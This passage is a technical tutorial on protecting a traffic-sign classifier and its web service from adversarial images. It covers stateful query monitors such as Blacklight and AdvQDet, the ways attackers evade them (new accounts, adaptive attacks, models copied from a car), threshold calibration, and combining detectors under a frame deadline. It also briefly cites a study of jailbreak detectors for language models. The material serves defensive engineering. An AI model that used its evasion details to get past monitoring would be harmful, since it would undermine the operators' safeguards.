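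2. Write all the values in one long row and slide a window along it, one value at a time. The window is 50 values long for ImageNet pictures and 20 for small colour pictures.
3. Put each window through a one-way hash function together with a secret random number, called a salt. The result is a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same window.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint.
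5. Count how many of them appear in each stored fingerprint, and flag the query if any stored fingerprint shares more than 25.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 − 50 + 1 = 150,479 windows, so the fingerprint is a tiny sample of their hashes. Two nearly identical images share most of their hashes, and therefore most of their largest hashes. An attacker without the salt cannot predict which windows the fingerprint will include.

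Blacklight can find matches quickly by filing each query under every hash in its fingerprint. A new query then takes 50 lookups, no matter how many are stored. Checking against 100,000 earlier fingerprints took a few milliseconds.

For example, suppose each image has ten values, the window is three values long, the fingerprint has four hashes, and the monitor flags a query with more than two matches. Quantisation turns the first image into 0 1 2 3 1 0 4 3 1 2. Its eight windows are 012, 123, 231, 310, 104, 043, 431 and 312. If their hashes are 17, 82, 45, 91, 33, 68, 74 and 26 (real ones are much longer), the fingerprint is 91, 82, 74 and 68.

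| Query | Pixel values | After quantisation | Fingerprint | Matches with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 20, 70, 130, 180, 90, 30, 210, 160, 52, 120 | 0 1 2 3 1 0 4 3 1 2 | 91, 82, 74, 68 | – |
| Slightly altered | 23, 67, 134, 178, 94, 28, 207, 163, 53, 122 | 0 1 2 3 1 0 4 3 1 2 | 91, 82, 74, 68 | 4 |
| Altered again | 22, 66, 130, 184, 88, 31, 212, 157, 48, 118 | 0 1 2 3 1 0 4 3 0 2 | 91, 82, 68, 55 | 3 |
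| Unrelated image | 155, 170, 112, 36, 81, 140, 222, 205, 64, 9 | 3 3 2 0 1 2 4 4 1 0 | 96, 88, 63, 51 | 0 |

In the second row, every value has changed by up to four grey levels, but quantisation removes all the changes. In the third row, the ninth value has dropped from 52 to 48 and crossed into a lower group. This changes the last two windows and replaces the hash 74, but three matches are still enough for a flag. The unrelated image also contains the window 012, but that window's hash, 17, is too small to be in the first image's fingerprint.

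### Blacklight's results

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries per attack. Blacklight noticed every attack before it finished, usually after two to six queries. Apart from one type, the Boundary attack, it flagged more than 90% of the queries in each attack. These are the results for traffic signs:

| Attack | Median queries to succeed, no monitor | Average queries before the first flag | Share of attack queries flagged |
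|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 2,994 | 2 | 100.0% |
| HSJA | 3,968 | 6 | 98.3% |
| NES, with scores | 24,829 | 2 | 98.7% |
| NES, labels only | over 100,000 | 3 | 98.0% |
| Boundary | over 100,000 | 22 | 64.0% |

When the service refused the flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded. The limit of 100,000 queries may partly explain this. If HSJA needs 3,968 answers and the service answers only 1.7% of its queries, HSJA would have to send about 233,000 queries.

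The limit cannot be the whole explanation, though. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary attack normally took a median of 2,076 queries, and Blacklight flagged 68.8% of its queries. By the same arithmetic, the attack should have succeeded after about 6,700 queries, but it never did. The refused queries were probably the close comparisons the attack depends on, so losing them hurt it more than losing the same number of other queries would have.

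The false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, but the test used standard image collections, in which nearly every picture shows a different scene. Users of a real service may upload several photographs of the same sign, or the same file twice. Exact copies are easy to exclude, since an attacker learns nothing new from them, but near copies are harder to exclude.

### One history per account

In 2019, Chen and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a separate query history for each account. A small network turns each image into an embedding of 256 numbers, which changes little when the image is rotated, shifted or brightened. The monitor averages the distances from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history and flags the query if the average falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the training images. When the monitor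 flags a query, the service closes the account and clears its history.

The measure of success was the number of accounts an attacker would need to make one adversarial example. The two attacks above triggered 288 and 6,377 flags on average. In both cases, that is one flag for every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a monitor that needs 50 neighbours.

But the monitor flags only one query in 51, less than 2%, and the service answers all the others. Li and colleagues tested this monitor against attackers who continued from new accounts, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. The method is therefore useful only if accounts are expensive or hard to open. Blacklight keeps one store for all users, so spreading the queries over many accounts does not help an attacker.

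### A learned embedding for all users

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, combined the two ideas by keeping learned embeddings in a single store for all users. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same photograph, including adversarial ones. The monitor flags a query if the cosine similarity between its embedding and any stored one is above 0.9, or 0.95 for small pictures.

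Across seven attack methods and five datasets, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. It needed 2.66 queries on average, and no attack succeeded. In the same tests, Blacklight detected only 50% within five queries. That figure understates its performance, because it detected three of the seven methods after an average of 7 to 11 queries, just past the five-query cutoff. With Blacklight in place, 1% of attacks succeeded.

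Searching a million embeddings took 8.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor. However, the encoder may cause problems for honest users, because a network trained to recognise cropped and shifted copies of a picture will probably also match two photographs a driver took of the same sign a moment apart.

### Adding a test of the scores

Lee, Fang and Chang addressed such false alarms in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026). A clean surveillance video contains many similar frames, which a monitor could mistake for an attack. Their method therefore groups similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores within each group depend on earlier scores. An attacker chooses each query based on previous answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of clean video frames to vary independently.

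Once a group has at least 15 queries, the monitor takes the label that the first query received and lists that label's score for every query in the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a series are related to earlier ones:

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) Σ ρ<sub>*k*</sub>² / (*n* − *k*).

Here *n* is the number of scores, and ρ<sub>*k*</sub> is the correlation between each score and the one *k* queries earlier. The sum runs over the chosen values of *k*. The monitor flags the group if a *Q* that large would occur less than 2.5% of the time in a series of unrelated scores.

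Suppose the score for "stop" falls in equal steps from 0.97 to 0.69 over 15 queries. The correlation between neighbouring scores is ρ<sub>1</sub> = 0.8. Using only *k* = 1, *Q* = 15 × 17 × 0.64 / 14 = 11.7. A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the monitor flags the group. If the scores moved up and down with a correlation of only 0.1, *Q* would be 0.18 and the group would pass.

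Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack into a stream of 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 video stills. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: false-alarm rate | ImageNet: detection rate | ImageNet: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
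| Two-phase method | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The two-phase method's false-alarm rate reached 0.09 for single attacks on ImageNet. The paper defines this rate in one place as the share of benign queries flagged, and in another as the share of flags that were false. The first definition is more likely, because under the second the two rates in each pair would add up to one.

Blacklight's false-alarm rate of 0.42 doesn't contradict the earlier figure of less than 0.1%, because most of the false alarms came from the video stills and the earlier test contained no video.

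The two-phase method takes longer to detect an attack, about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, but this is still early for an attack that needs thousands of queries. The computation took about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet query without a graphics processor.

### Making fingerprints harder to evade

Attackers who knew about the earlier monitors have evaded both the 2019 method and Blacklight. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues propose making the fingerprint less predictable. Their first phase adds a secret offset before quantising, sorts the values into wider groups of 80 grey levels and occasionally rounds a value up at random. The rounding affects on average one value in every two windows, so it leaves about 60% of windows unchanged. The monitor also picks at random which windows to compare. In their tests on 20 images per dataset, no adaptive attack succeeded within 50,000 queries,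 even with the first phase alone.

AdvQDet, by Wang and colleagues, relies on training instead of randomness, and six adaptive attacks also failed against it. The two studies disagree about the older system, Blacklight. Using versions of the same two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got past Blacklight every time, while Lee and colleagues never did. Such results evidently depend on how the tester sets up the attack, so the newer monitors' perfect scores may not hold against other attackers.

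### Why these monitors suit an API better than a camera

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on monitors that compare features of images. Let *M* be the average distance between two benign queries and α the chance that the monitor mistakes such a pair for an attack. Suppose the distance between two images' features is always between *K<sub>L</sub>* and *K<sub>U</sub>* times the distance between the images. Then

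detection rate ≤ probability that the attacker's change is no larger than (*K<sub>U</sub>* / *K<sub>L</sub>*) · *M* / (1 − α).

A low false-alarm rate requires a distance threshold smaller than the gap between most pairs of benign queries. If benign queries are close together, the threshold has to be so small that the monitor also misses attack queries.

While the car waits at a red light, two frames might differ by about one grey level per value, an L2 distance of roughly 400. Suppose an attacker's queries are 800 apart, *K<sub>U</sub>* / *K<sub>L</sub>* is 1 and α is 1%. The limit is 400 / 0.99 = 404, about half the distance between queries, so the monitor would miss practically every attack query. Unrelated photographs sent to an API might differ by 80 levels per value, a distance of about 31,000. The limit is then far above 800 and does not restrict the monitor, although the theorem does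 not guarantee that the monitor will detect anything.

Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints from Blacklight and a similar system on up to a million images. A higher detection rate always came with a higher false-alarm rate.

The second phase of the 2026 method helps with a fixed camera. In a separate test, it flagged none of 100 sequences of successive video stills, while Blacklight flagged 96 to 100 of them, depending on the settings for each dataset. But the sign camera moves with the car, so a stop sign looks larger as the car approaches, and the score for "stop" may climb steadily. If the score rises in equal steps over 15 frames, *Q* is 11.7, the same as for the falling scores in the attack. Both phases could therefore flag a clean approach to a sign.

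A stateful monitor is also less necessary on the camera, because someone who sticks a patch on a sign does not send the car thousands of trial images. The carmaker should put the monitor on its web service, where an attacker might send such images to prepare an attack.

### Attacks prepared on a copy of the model

A stateful monitor cannot observe an attack that someone prepares on another model. The attacker can train a similar classifier, or extract the real one from a purchased car, and send the service only the finished image. Chen and colleagues measured how well such attacks transfer between two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The second network misclassified 73.8% of images made on the first with FGSM, a single-step attack, compared with 7.8% of clean images.

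They then retrained the second network on adversarial images made with several other networks. Its error rate under FGSM fell to 14.4%, no higher than its error rate on clean images, 14.6%. However, the error rate on clean images had nearly doubled with retraining. Li and colleagues combined the same kind of training with Blacklight, and both defenses still worked.

An attacker who will accept any misclassified image doesn't need to send similar queries either. As Chen and colleagues note, a classifier that is 92% accurate gets about one image in 13 wrong, so sending ordinary images will soon produce an error.

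### Turning flagged queries into stored regions

Flagged queries show which images attackers are working on and can supply new entries for the region store. Lee and colleagues mention forensic investigation as one use of them. An operator should not store them all, however, because most will not be adversarial examples:

- Early queries often still get the correct label.
- Some attacks, including Boundary and HSJA, start from a genuine picture of the label they want. A query from the start of such an attack may really show a speed-limit sign, and a stored region around it would cause false alarms.
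- False alarms put ordinary pictures among the flagged queries.

Before storing an image, the operator should run the classifier on it again and check that the label is wrong and that a person would give a different one. For a certified region, the image must also lie within the perturbation budget of a clean source image.

Few flagged queries will pass these checks if the service stops attacks early. When it refuses queries from the third one onwards, the attacker never reaches a finished adversarial example. The operator can instead run standard attacks privately on the same source image, with full access to the model. PARADE, the box-shrinking method, can then turn the results into a certified region. If the attacker later succeeds on a copy of the model and sends the finished image, it may fall in that region, especially if the operator's attacks resemble the attacker's.

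A region can also remain adversarial after the query history is cleared. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's fingerprints and changing the salt every day or two. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack that worked around daily resets would have taken about three years, but an attacker who already has a finished adversarial image can send it again after a reset, when only the region store would detect it.

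### What the service has to keep

The storage needed depends on what the monitor keeps of each query. For a million images of 224 × 224 pixels:

| Record | Bytes per query | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, one byte per value | 150,528 | 151 GB |
| AdvQDet embedding, 512 numbers | 2,048 | 2.0 GB |
| Blacklight fingerprint, 50 hashes | 1,600 | 1.6 GB |
| 2019 embedding, 256 numbers at two bytes each | 512 | 0.5 GB |

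The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Dashcam pictures contain faces, number plates and places, and Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Embeddings still describe the content of the images, so someone with access to the store could search it for pictures of a particular scene. Salted hashes reveal less, because someone with the salt can test whether a user sent a particular picture but generally cannot reconstruct an unknown picture from its fingerprint.

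For the same reason, an operator cannot build a region from a fingerprint. One solution is to keep only fingerprints for ordinary queries and save the image itself when the monitor flags a query. With Blacklight, this would lose the first few images of a typical attack and keep most of the rest. The operator can delete the false alarms after the label checks, so few honest users' pictures stay on file.

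## Setting thresholds and ordering the checks

Most detectors score each frame, and the monitor flags frames that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. An operating point is a threshold together with the detection rate and false-alarm rate it produces. On the sign camera, the checks must also finish before the next frame arrives.

### How many flags are real

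At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor raises 5,400 false flags an hour on the camera's 108,000 frames. If one frame in a million is adversarial, the camera records one about every nine hours. A monitor that detects 94% of adversarial frames then raises about 0.1 true flags an hour, so only one flag in about 53,000 is real.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula, for detectors of AI-generated pictures:

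share of flags that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Half the flags are real when π*d* = (1 − π)*f*, where π is the base rate (the share of all inputs that are adversarial), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With a base rate of one in a million and a detection rate of 94%, this requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.94 in a million, or one false flag every ten hours. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught every attack, with a false-alarm rate of 5% only one flag in 50,000 would be real.

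Published tests rarely use realistic base rates. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) measured how the base rate affects a defence for models that describe images. The share of flagged images that were adversarial fell from 96% when half the test images were clean to 57% when 95% were clean, although the detection rate stayed above 99%. By the formula, at a base rate of one in a million, only about one flagged image in 40,000 would be adversarial.

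An operator can raise the base rate by checking only the inputs that matter, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests for deepfake defences. If the car passes 40 signs an hour and each is readable in 65 frames, the monitor would need to check only 2,600 frames an hour. This would cut false flags from 5,400 to 130 an hour, and about one flag in 1,300 would be real.

That assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 5% on frames with signs, which are harder than frames of empty road. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector for language models flagged 12% of ordinary benign cases but 39% of benign cases that resembled attacks. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on the same mix of frames that the monitor will check.

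### How much clean data confirms a low rate

If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of no alarms in *n* independent clean frames is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a test needs 3 million frames without an alarm, or about 28 hours of video. If one false alarm occurs, the test needs about 4.7 million frames.

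However, video frames are not independent. If glare on a sign triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably trigger one in the next. Twenty-eight hours of driving includes only about 1,100 approaches to a sign. In the extreme case, where every frame of an approach gives the same result, the operator has 1,100 independent tests instead of 3 million. Seeing no false alarms then shows only that the false-alarm rate on signs is below 3/1,100, or 0.27%.

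Confirming a rate of one in a million would take 3 million approaches, or 75,000 hours of driving. 1,000 cars could collect that if each drove for 75 hours, but cars that pass the same signs in the same weather provide less evidence than the same number of approaches in varied conditions.

### Percentile and conformal thresholds

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the scores on clean images, as with trapdoors. Kadvil and colleagues also aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On three models, the complete detector flagged 4.0%, 4.6% and 7.0% of clean images, even after a later check had cleared some of them. When they applied the same thresholds to another photograph collection, the detector flagged more clean images.

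Conformal prediction corrects the percentile for the limited number of scores. It requires the new clean score to be exchangeable with the *n* stored ones, meaning that all orderings of the *n* + 1 scores are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest stored score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

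With 99 clean scores and α = 5%, *k* is 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new clean score exceeds it only if it ranks 96th to 100th among all 100 scores, which has a 5% chance.

This guarantee holds on average over the sets of clean images the operator might have collected. With 99 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 0.99<sup>99</sup> = 37% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 1%. To be 95% confident of a rate below 1%, the operator needs 299 scores. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an existing algorithm that chooses thresholds with this stronger guarantee. For a rate of one in a million, the average guarantee requires about a million clean scores and the stronger one about 3 million.

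AdvScan, the power-based detector by Paul and Zuzak, needs far less data because it assumes that clean scores follow a bell curve. It fits the curve to about 100 scores per label and flags an input if, under that curve, fewer than one in 100,000 clean inputs would have a score that extreme. If the assumption holds, that would mean about one false alarm an hour on the sign camera. Paul and Zuzak tested the fit, but 100 scores give almost no information about events that happen once in 100,000 inputs. Their test on about 68,000 clean inputs was also too small to confirm such a rate.

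### One score for each approach

Successive video frames are not exchangeable with frames from other drives, so a conformal threshold on single frames has no guarantee. Researchers who monitor robots solve the same problem by using one score per run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) records the highest score in each successful run and sets the threshold from those maxima, which bounds the chance of any false alarm during a run.

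For the sign camera, a run would be one approach to a sign. With 999 clean approaches and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest maximum, and at most 5% of new clean approaches will trigger an alarm. At 40 signs an hour, that is at most two false alarms. If the threshold instead flagged 5% of single clean frames, and the 65 frames of an approach were independent, 1 − 0.95<sup>65</sup> = 96% of clean approaches would contain at least one false flag.

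Counting approaches to a sign instead of individual frames also changes the base rate. If each altered sign produces 65 adversarial frames, a rate of one adversarial frame in a million means one altered sign in about 600 hours. The monitor would still raise about 1,200 false alarms for each altered sign.

A threshold can also vary during the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes the average score at each time step from one set of successful runs and uses a second set to decide how far above that average the threshold should be. A sign camera could vary the threshold with distance to the sign instead of time, because distant signs look small and blurred and are likely to have higher scores.

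Conformal methods can also bound misses. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) takes the hardest frame that the monitor should recognise in each run and sets the threshold so that the monitor recognises most of these frames. For attacks, such a bound would hold only if future attacks were exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and attackers have no reason to keep their attacks similar.

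### Thresholds for each label

Scores for clean images can differ between labels. Suppose 99% of genuine stop signs score below 0.3, while 99% of genuine speed-limit signs score below 0.6. With a single threshold of 0.6, the monitor misses an altered sign that the model labels "stop" with a detector score of 0.5, although almost no genuine stop sign scores that high. A threshold of 0.3 for every label would catch it but might flag a large share of the speed-limit signs. Trapdoors, DEM and AdvScan therefore use a separate threshold for each label.

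The disadvantage of per-label thresholds is that each label needs its own clean data. Confirming a false-alarm rate of one in a million for each of 43 labels would take 129 million independent frames, and many signs are rare. With 200 clean images of a sign, the lowest false-alarm rate a conformal threshold can guarantee is 1/201, or about 0.5%. An operator can pool similar labels, such as all the speed limits, if their scores on clean images are similar.

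The overall false-alarm rate is the average of the labels' rates, weighted by how often each label occurs. An operator can therefore accept a higher false-alarm rate on a rare label if mistakes with it are dangerous. If "end of speed limit" makes up 0.1% of the frames checked, a false-alarm rate of 2% on that label adds 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate.

### Why the area under the curve hides what matters

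Many studies report only AUROC, which summarises how well a detector ranks attacks above clean images at all possible thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms. Two invented detectors show the problem:

- Detector X scores one clean image in 1,000 above every attack, and every other clean image below every attack. Its AUROC is 99.9%, but it catches nothing until the false-alarm rate reaches 0.1%, or 108 false flags an hour.
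- Detector Y scores 90% of attacks above every clean image and cannot distinguish the other 10% from clean images. Its AUROC is only 95%, but it catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms.

For the sign camera, Y is much better.

Detectors of unfamiliar images have a related problem. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows that they can miss many such images at a fixed threshold despite a high AUROC. One detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and the detector was then tested on three other image collections. AUROC was 99%, 98% and 90%, but the detector missed 4%, 11% and 51% of the images, respectively. Studies often adjust the threshold to each test collection, but a deployed monitor can't do this because its future inputs are unknown. The paper recommends fixing one threshold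 in advance, using clean data or a separate validation set, and reporting both error rates at that threshold.

Small changes in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. For one type of attack, allowing the false-alarm rate to rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the detection rate from 11% to 100%. An operator who chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because it is a round number would have missed at least 89% of those attacks.

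### Combining two detectors

Suppose detector A catches 90% of attacks, detector B catches 60%, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor can flag a frame if either detector does, or only if both do. The "either" rule misses an attack only when both detectors miss it, so if their errors are independent, it detects 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96% of attacks. The "both" rule detects 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The last column of the table assumes that one frame in a million is adversarial.

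| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False flags an hour | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | 1% | 1,080 | 1 in 11,000 |
| B alone | 60% | 1% | 1,080 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Either | 96% | 1.99% | 2,149 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Both | 54% | 0.01% | 11 | 1 in 190 |

Detectors' errors are rarely independent, because the same glare or dirt can trigger false alarms in both. Suppose 1% of clean frames have glare, and each detector independently flags half of those and 0.5% of the rest. Each detector's overall false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but both flag about 0.25% of clean frames, 25 times the rate in the table. This raises the number of false flags from 11 to about 270 an hour.

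Without assuming independence, the "both" rule's false-alarm rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and its detection rate from 50% to 60%. The "either" rule has a false-alarm rate between 1% and 2% and a detection rate between 90% and 100%. An operator can keep the "either" rule's false-alarm rate to at most 1%, however the false alarms overlap, by setting each detector's rate to 0.5%.

Published results show the same trade-off. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combined two predictors of robot failures. Raising an alarm when either predictor fired caught every failure but produced false alarms very often, while requiring both to fire caught 91% of failures with far fewer false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a learned combination of detectors for AI-generated images. The combination had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of one of its member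 detectors. If 1% of images were AI-generated, only 13% of the combination's flags would be correct, compared with 57% for the single detector.

A match in a certified region should raise a flag by itself, because the verifier has already proved that the model's label is wrong. Also requiring a positive result from a detector would only add misses.

### Voting over several frames

A camera can also combine the results from successive frames. Under a three-of-five rule, the monitor raises an alarm when at least three of the last five frames have flags. If each frame has a flag with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm is

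10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For *p* = 5%, a three-of-five rule gives a false-flag rate of about 0.12%, which cuts the 5,400 false flags an hour to about 125. It also improves detection if the detector is good, from 94% for one frame to 99.8% for five. But it lowers the detection rate of a weak detector. TERMon flagged 16.1% of PGD images, and the rule would reduce that to about 3%.

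These figures rely on the assumption of independence even more than those for two detectors. If a harmless sticker triggers a flag in every frame of an approach, the vote will also produce a false alarm. If a detector misses an altered sign because of the sign's pattern, it may miss it in all 65 frames. The operator should measure the voting rule's error rates on whole approaches rather than calculate them from single frames.

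Voting also takes time. The third flag comes two to four frames (67 to 133 milliseconds) after the first. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.9 to 1.9 metres in that time.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a delay on a system that detects stop signs. A tracker predicts where each sign should appear next. If a sign suddenly disappears and stays missing for a set number of frames, the system runs up to ten randomly altered versions of its object detector to find it again. In outdoor tests with a printed patch, the attack hid the sign in 3.3% of frames when the system waited for one missing frame, 5.8% when it waited for three and 7.9% when it waited for five. They chose three because, with a wait of one frame, the system ran the altered detectors almost every time it briefly lost a sign.

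In the simulations, the car never missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, but it occasionally did at 40 km/h. A version that ran all ten altered detectors on every frame missed no stops. The simulated car also had its own voting rule and began to brake only after detecting the sign in three frames, two of them consecutive. An operator has to add up these delays, because each one shortens the distance left for braking.

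### The time budget for a frame

The sign camera has 33 milliseconds per frame. Suppose the classifier takes 15, and the region lookup and two fast detectors together take another 3. That leaves 15 milliseconds, too little for a detector that takes 40.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which the slow detector runs only on frames that a fast detector has flagged. With the "either" rule and false-alarm rates of 1% each, the two fast detectors flag about 2% of clean frames. The slow detector then adds an average of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 milliseconds per frame, bringing the average total to 18.8 milliseconds.

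The average processing time doesn't show how often frames miss their deadlines. About 2,150 times an hour, the slow detector runs and the frame takes 15 + 3 + 40 = 58 milliseconds, missing its deadline by about 25. If the system processes frames in order, the next frame starts late and also misses its deadline, by about 9 milliseconds. The 95th percentile of the processing time is 18 milliseconds, but the 99th is 58. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for robot-control models, reports both percentiles, which is good practice for any system with a deadline.

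Flags also tend to come in groups. An altered sign, for example, could send all 65 frames of an approach to the slow detector. Each frame would add about 25 milliseconds to the delay, so the last result would arrive 1.6 seconds late. At 50 km/h, the car would have travelled another 22 metres by then.

### Published timings

In recent measurements on a small computer for vehicles and robots, Wu and colleagues' cascade processed 68.7 frames a second when there was no attack, and its tracker took only 3% of the object detector's running time. When an attack triggered the extra detectors, the speed fell to 13.9 frames a second, compared with 5.4 when all ten ran on every frame. The cascade met their 100-millisecond deadline, but under attack it would fall behind a camera recording 30 frames a second.

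Running time varies more with the defence by Kadvil and colleagues. Describing an image takes 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 seconds if the fast check finds the image clean, and 22.9 seconds if the image goes through every stage. The average was 12.8 seconds when half the images were clean and 3.8 seconds when 95% were. A monitor tested only on balanced data can therefore look much slower than it would be in normal use.

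A cascade saves little time if the slow stage runs often. If the fast stage takes *t*<sub>1</sub>, the slow stage takes *t*<sub>2</sub> and a share *q* of frames need both, the average time per frame is *t*<sub>1</sub> + *qt*<sub>2</sub>. In the system that *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes, the slow stage ran on 53% of frames, and the cascade reduced the models' running time by only 5%, from 47.8 to 45.4 milliseconds. Work outside the models, such as loading and decoding images, took more than 51 milliseconds, so an operator should time the whole path from the camera to the verdict.

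Running times from different studies are hard to compare. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) reports 1.58 seconds per image for SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches, and 7.98 seconds for another, DIFFender. Wu and colleagues measured SAC at 5.6 times the running time of their undefended object detector, so SAC would take about 80 milliseconds on their small computer. Both SAC times are too slow for the sign camera, but the first is about 20 times the second.

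### Keeping the deadline

An operator can move the slow detector to parallel hardware so that the classifier never has to wait for it. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes a detector that compares a classifier with several helper models. The helpers run at the same time as the classifier, so the detector adds only 0.136 milliseconds to the classifier's 0.47 milliseconds. For the sign camera, a 40-millisecond detector on a separate processor can check 25 frames a second. If every frame of an approach is flagged, the detector falls about 0.4 seconds behind the camera over 65 frames, unless it skips one frame in six.

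Sending data to a second processor also takes time. AdvScan took about 2.6 milliseconds, including the classifier, when everything ran on one chip. Paul and Zuzak calculated that sending the power recording to another chip would raise the total to 12.6 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 milliseconds over a slow one. The recording is only 10 kilobytes, about a fifteenth the size of a camera frame.

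Another remedy is to accept delayed results from the detector. Paul and Zuzak describe two modes for theirs. In gated mode, it withholds the classifier's answer until the check is complete. In passive mode, it releases the answer immediately and raises an alarm later if necessary, so the system may briefly act on a wrong label. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.6 metres during a 40-millisecond delay, which is acceptable if it can still reverse its decision. The sign camera could use gated mode for the region lookup, which is fast, and passive mode for the slow detector.

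The monitor also needs a default for checks that do not finish in time. If it treats a timeout as a pass, the slow detector provides no protection when it is overloaded. If it treats a timeout as a flag, up to 2,150 clean frames an hour could be flagged. It could also mark the frame as undecided and leave it out of the vote. Whatever the default, the operator should include timeouts when measuring the detection and false-alarm rates.

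Attackers can also try to make a system slow instead of wrong, so the monitor should limit how much work it accepts. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that made an object tracker miss a 50-millisecond deadline on every frame. A defence that capped the tracker's workload reduced the share of missed deadlines to 0.7% and added about 1 millisecond per frame, but it did not restore the tracker's accuracy.

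### Choosing an operating point

The choice of threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Shan and colleagues tested a model with a trapdoor for every label against six standard attacks, all by attackers unaware of the defence. The lowest detection rate for any attack was 94.0% at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 88.3% at 2%. On the sign camera, the stricter 2% threshold would remove 3,240 false flags an hour. If one frame in a million is adversarial, it would also miss one more adversarial frame about every 160 hours. The looser 5% threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a missed frame is more than about 526,000 times as harmful as a false flag. That could be true if a flag only triggers another check, but not if it makes the car brake.

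The table compares four setups for the sign camera. The fast checks are detectors A and B with the "either" rule. The slow detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. All errors are independent, and the times include the classifier.

| Setup | Detection rate | False flags an hour | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast checks only | 96% | 2,149 | 18 ms | 18 ms |
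| Slow detector on every frame | 90% | 1,080 | 55 ms | 55 ms |
| Slow detector on flagged frames | 86% | 21 | 18.8 ms | 58 ms |
| Fast checks, three of five frames | 99.9% | 8 | 18 ms | 18 ms, plus the wait for more frames |

The voting setup looks best on every measure except delay, but its advantage depends almost entirely on errors being independent between frames. If errors last for a whole approach, its results match those of the fast checks alone. The cascade is less vulnerable to this because the slow detector can use a different signal. An operator could combine the two by sending a sign to the slow detector only after the fast checks flag three of five frames, which would also reduce the load on the second processor.

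The final choice of threshold should be based on recorded drives. The robot study that used one maximum per run describes a suitable procedure. It statistically tests each candidate threshold against two requirements: few successful runs may contain a false alarm, and enough failed runs must trigger an alarm before the failure. For the sign camera, the alarm must come before the car has to start braking. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, the procedure selects the one with the highest rate of early detection. If none passes, it selects no threshold, and the operator needs a better detector or more data.

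## Acting on a flagged input

A flag has no effect until the system acts on it. A car that flags the altered stop sign could ignore the "speed limit" label, slow down, or try to work out the right label. A web service that receives the same picture has more time and more options.

| Action | What it needs | Speed | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to give a label | A user or system that can manage without one | Immediate | An honest user gets no answer | Shuts out honest users, and learns what triggers a flag |
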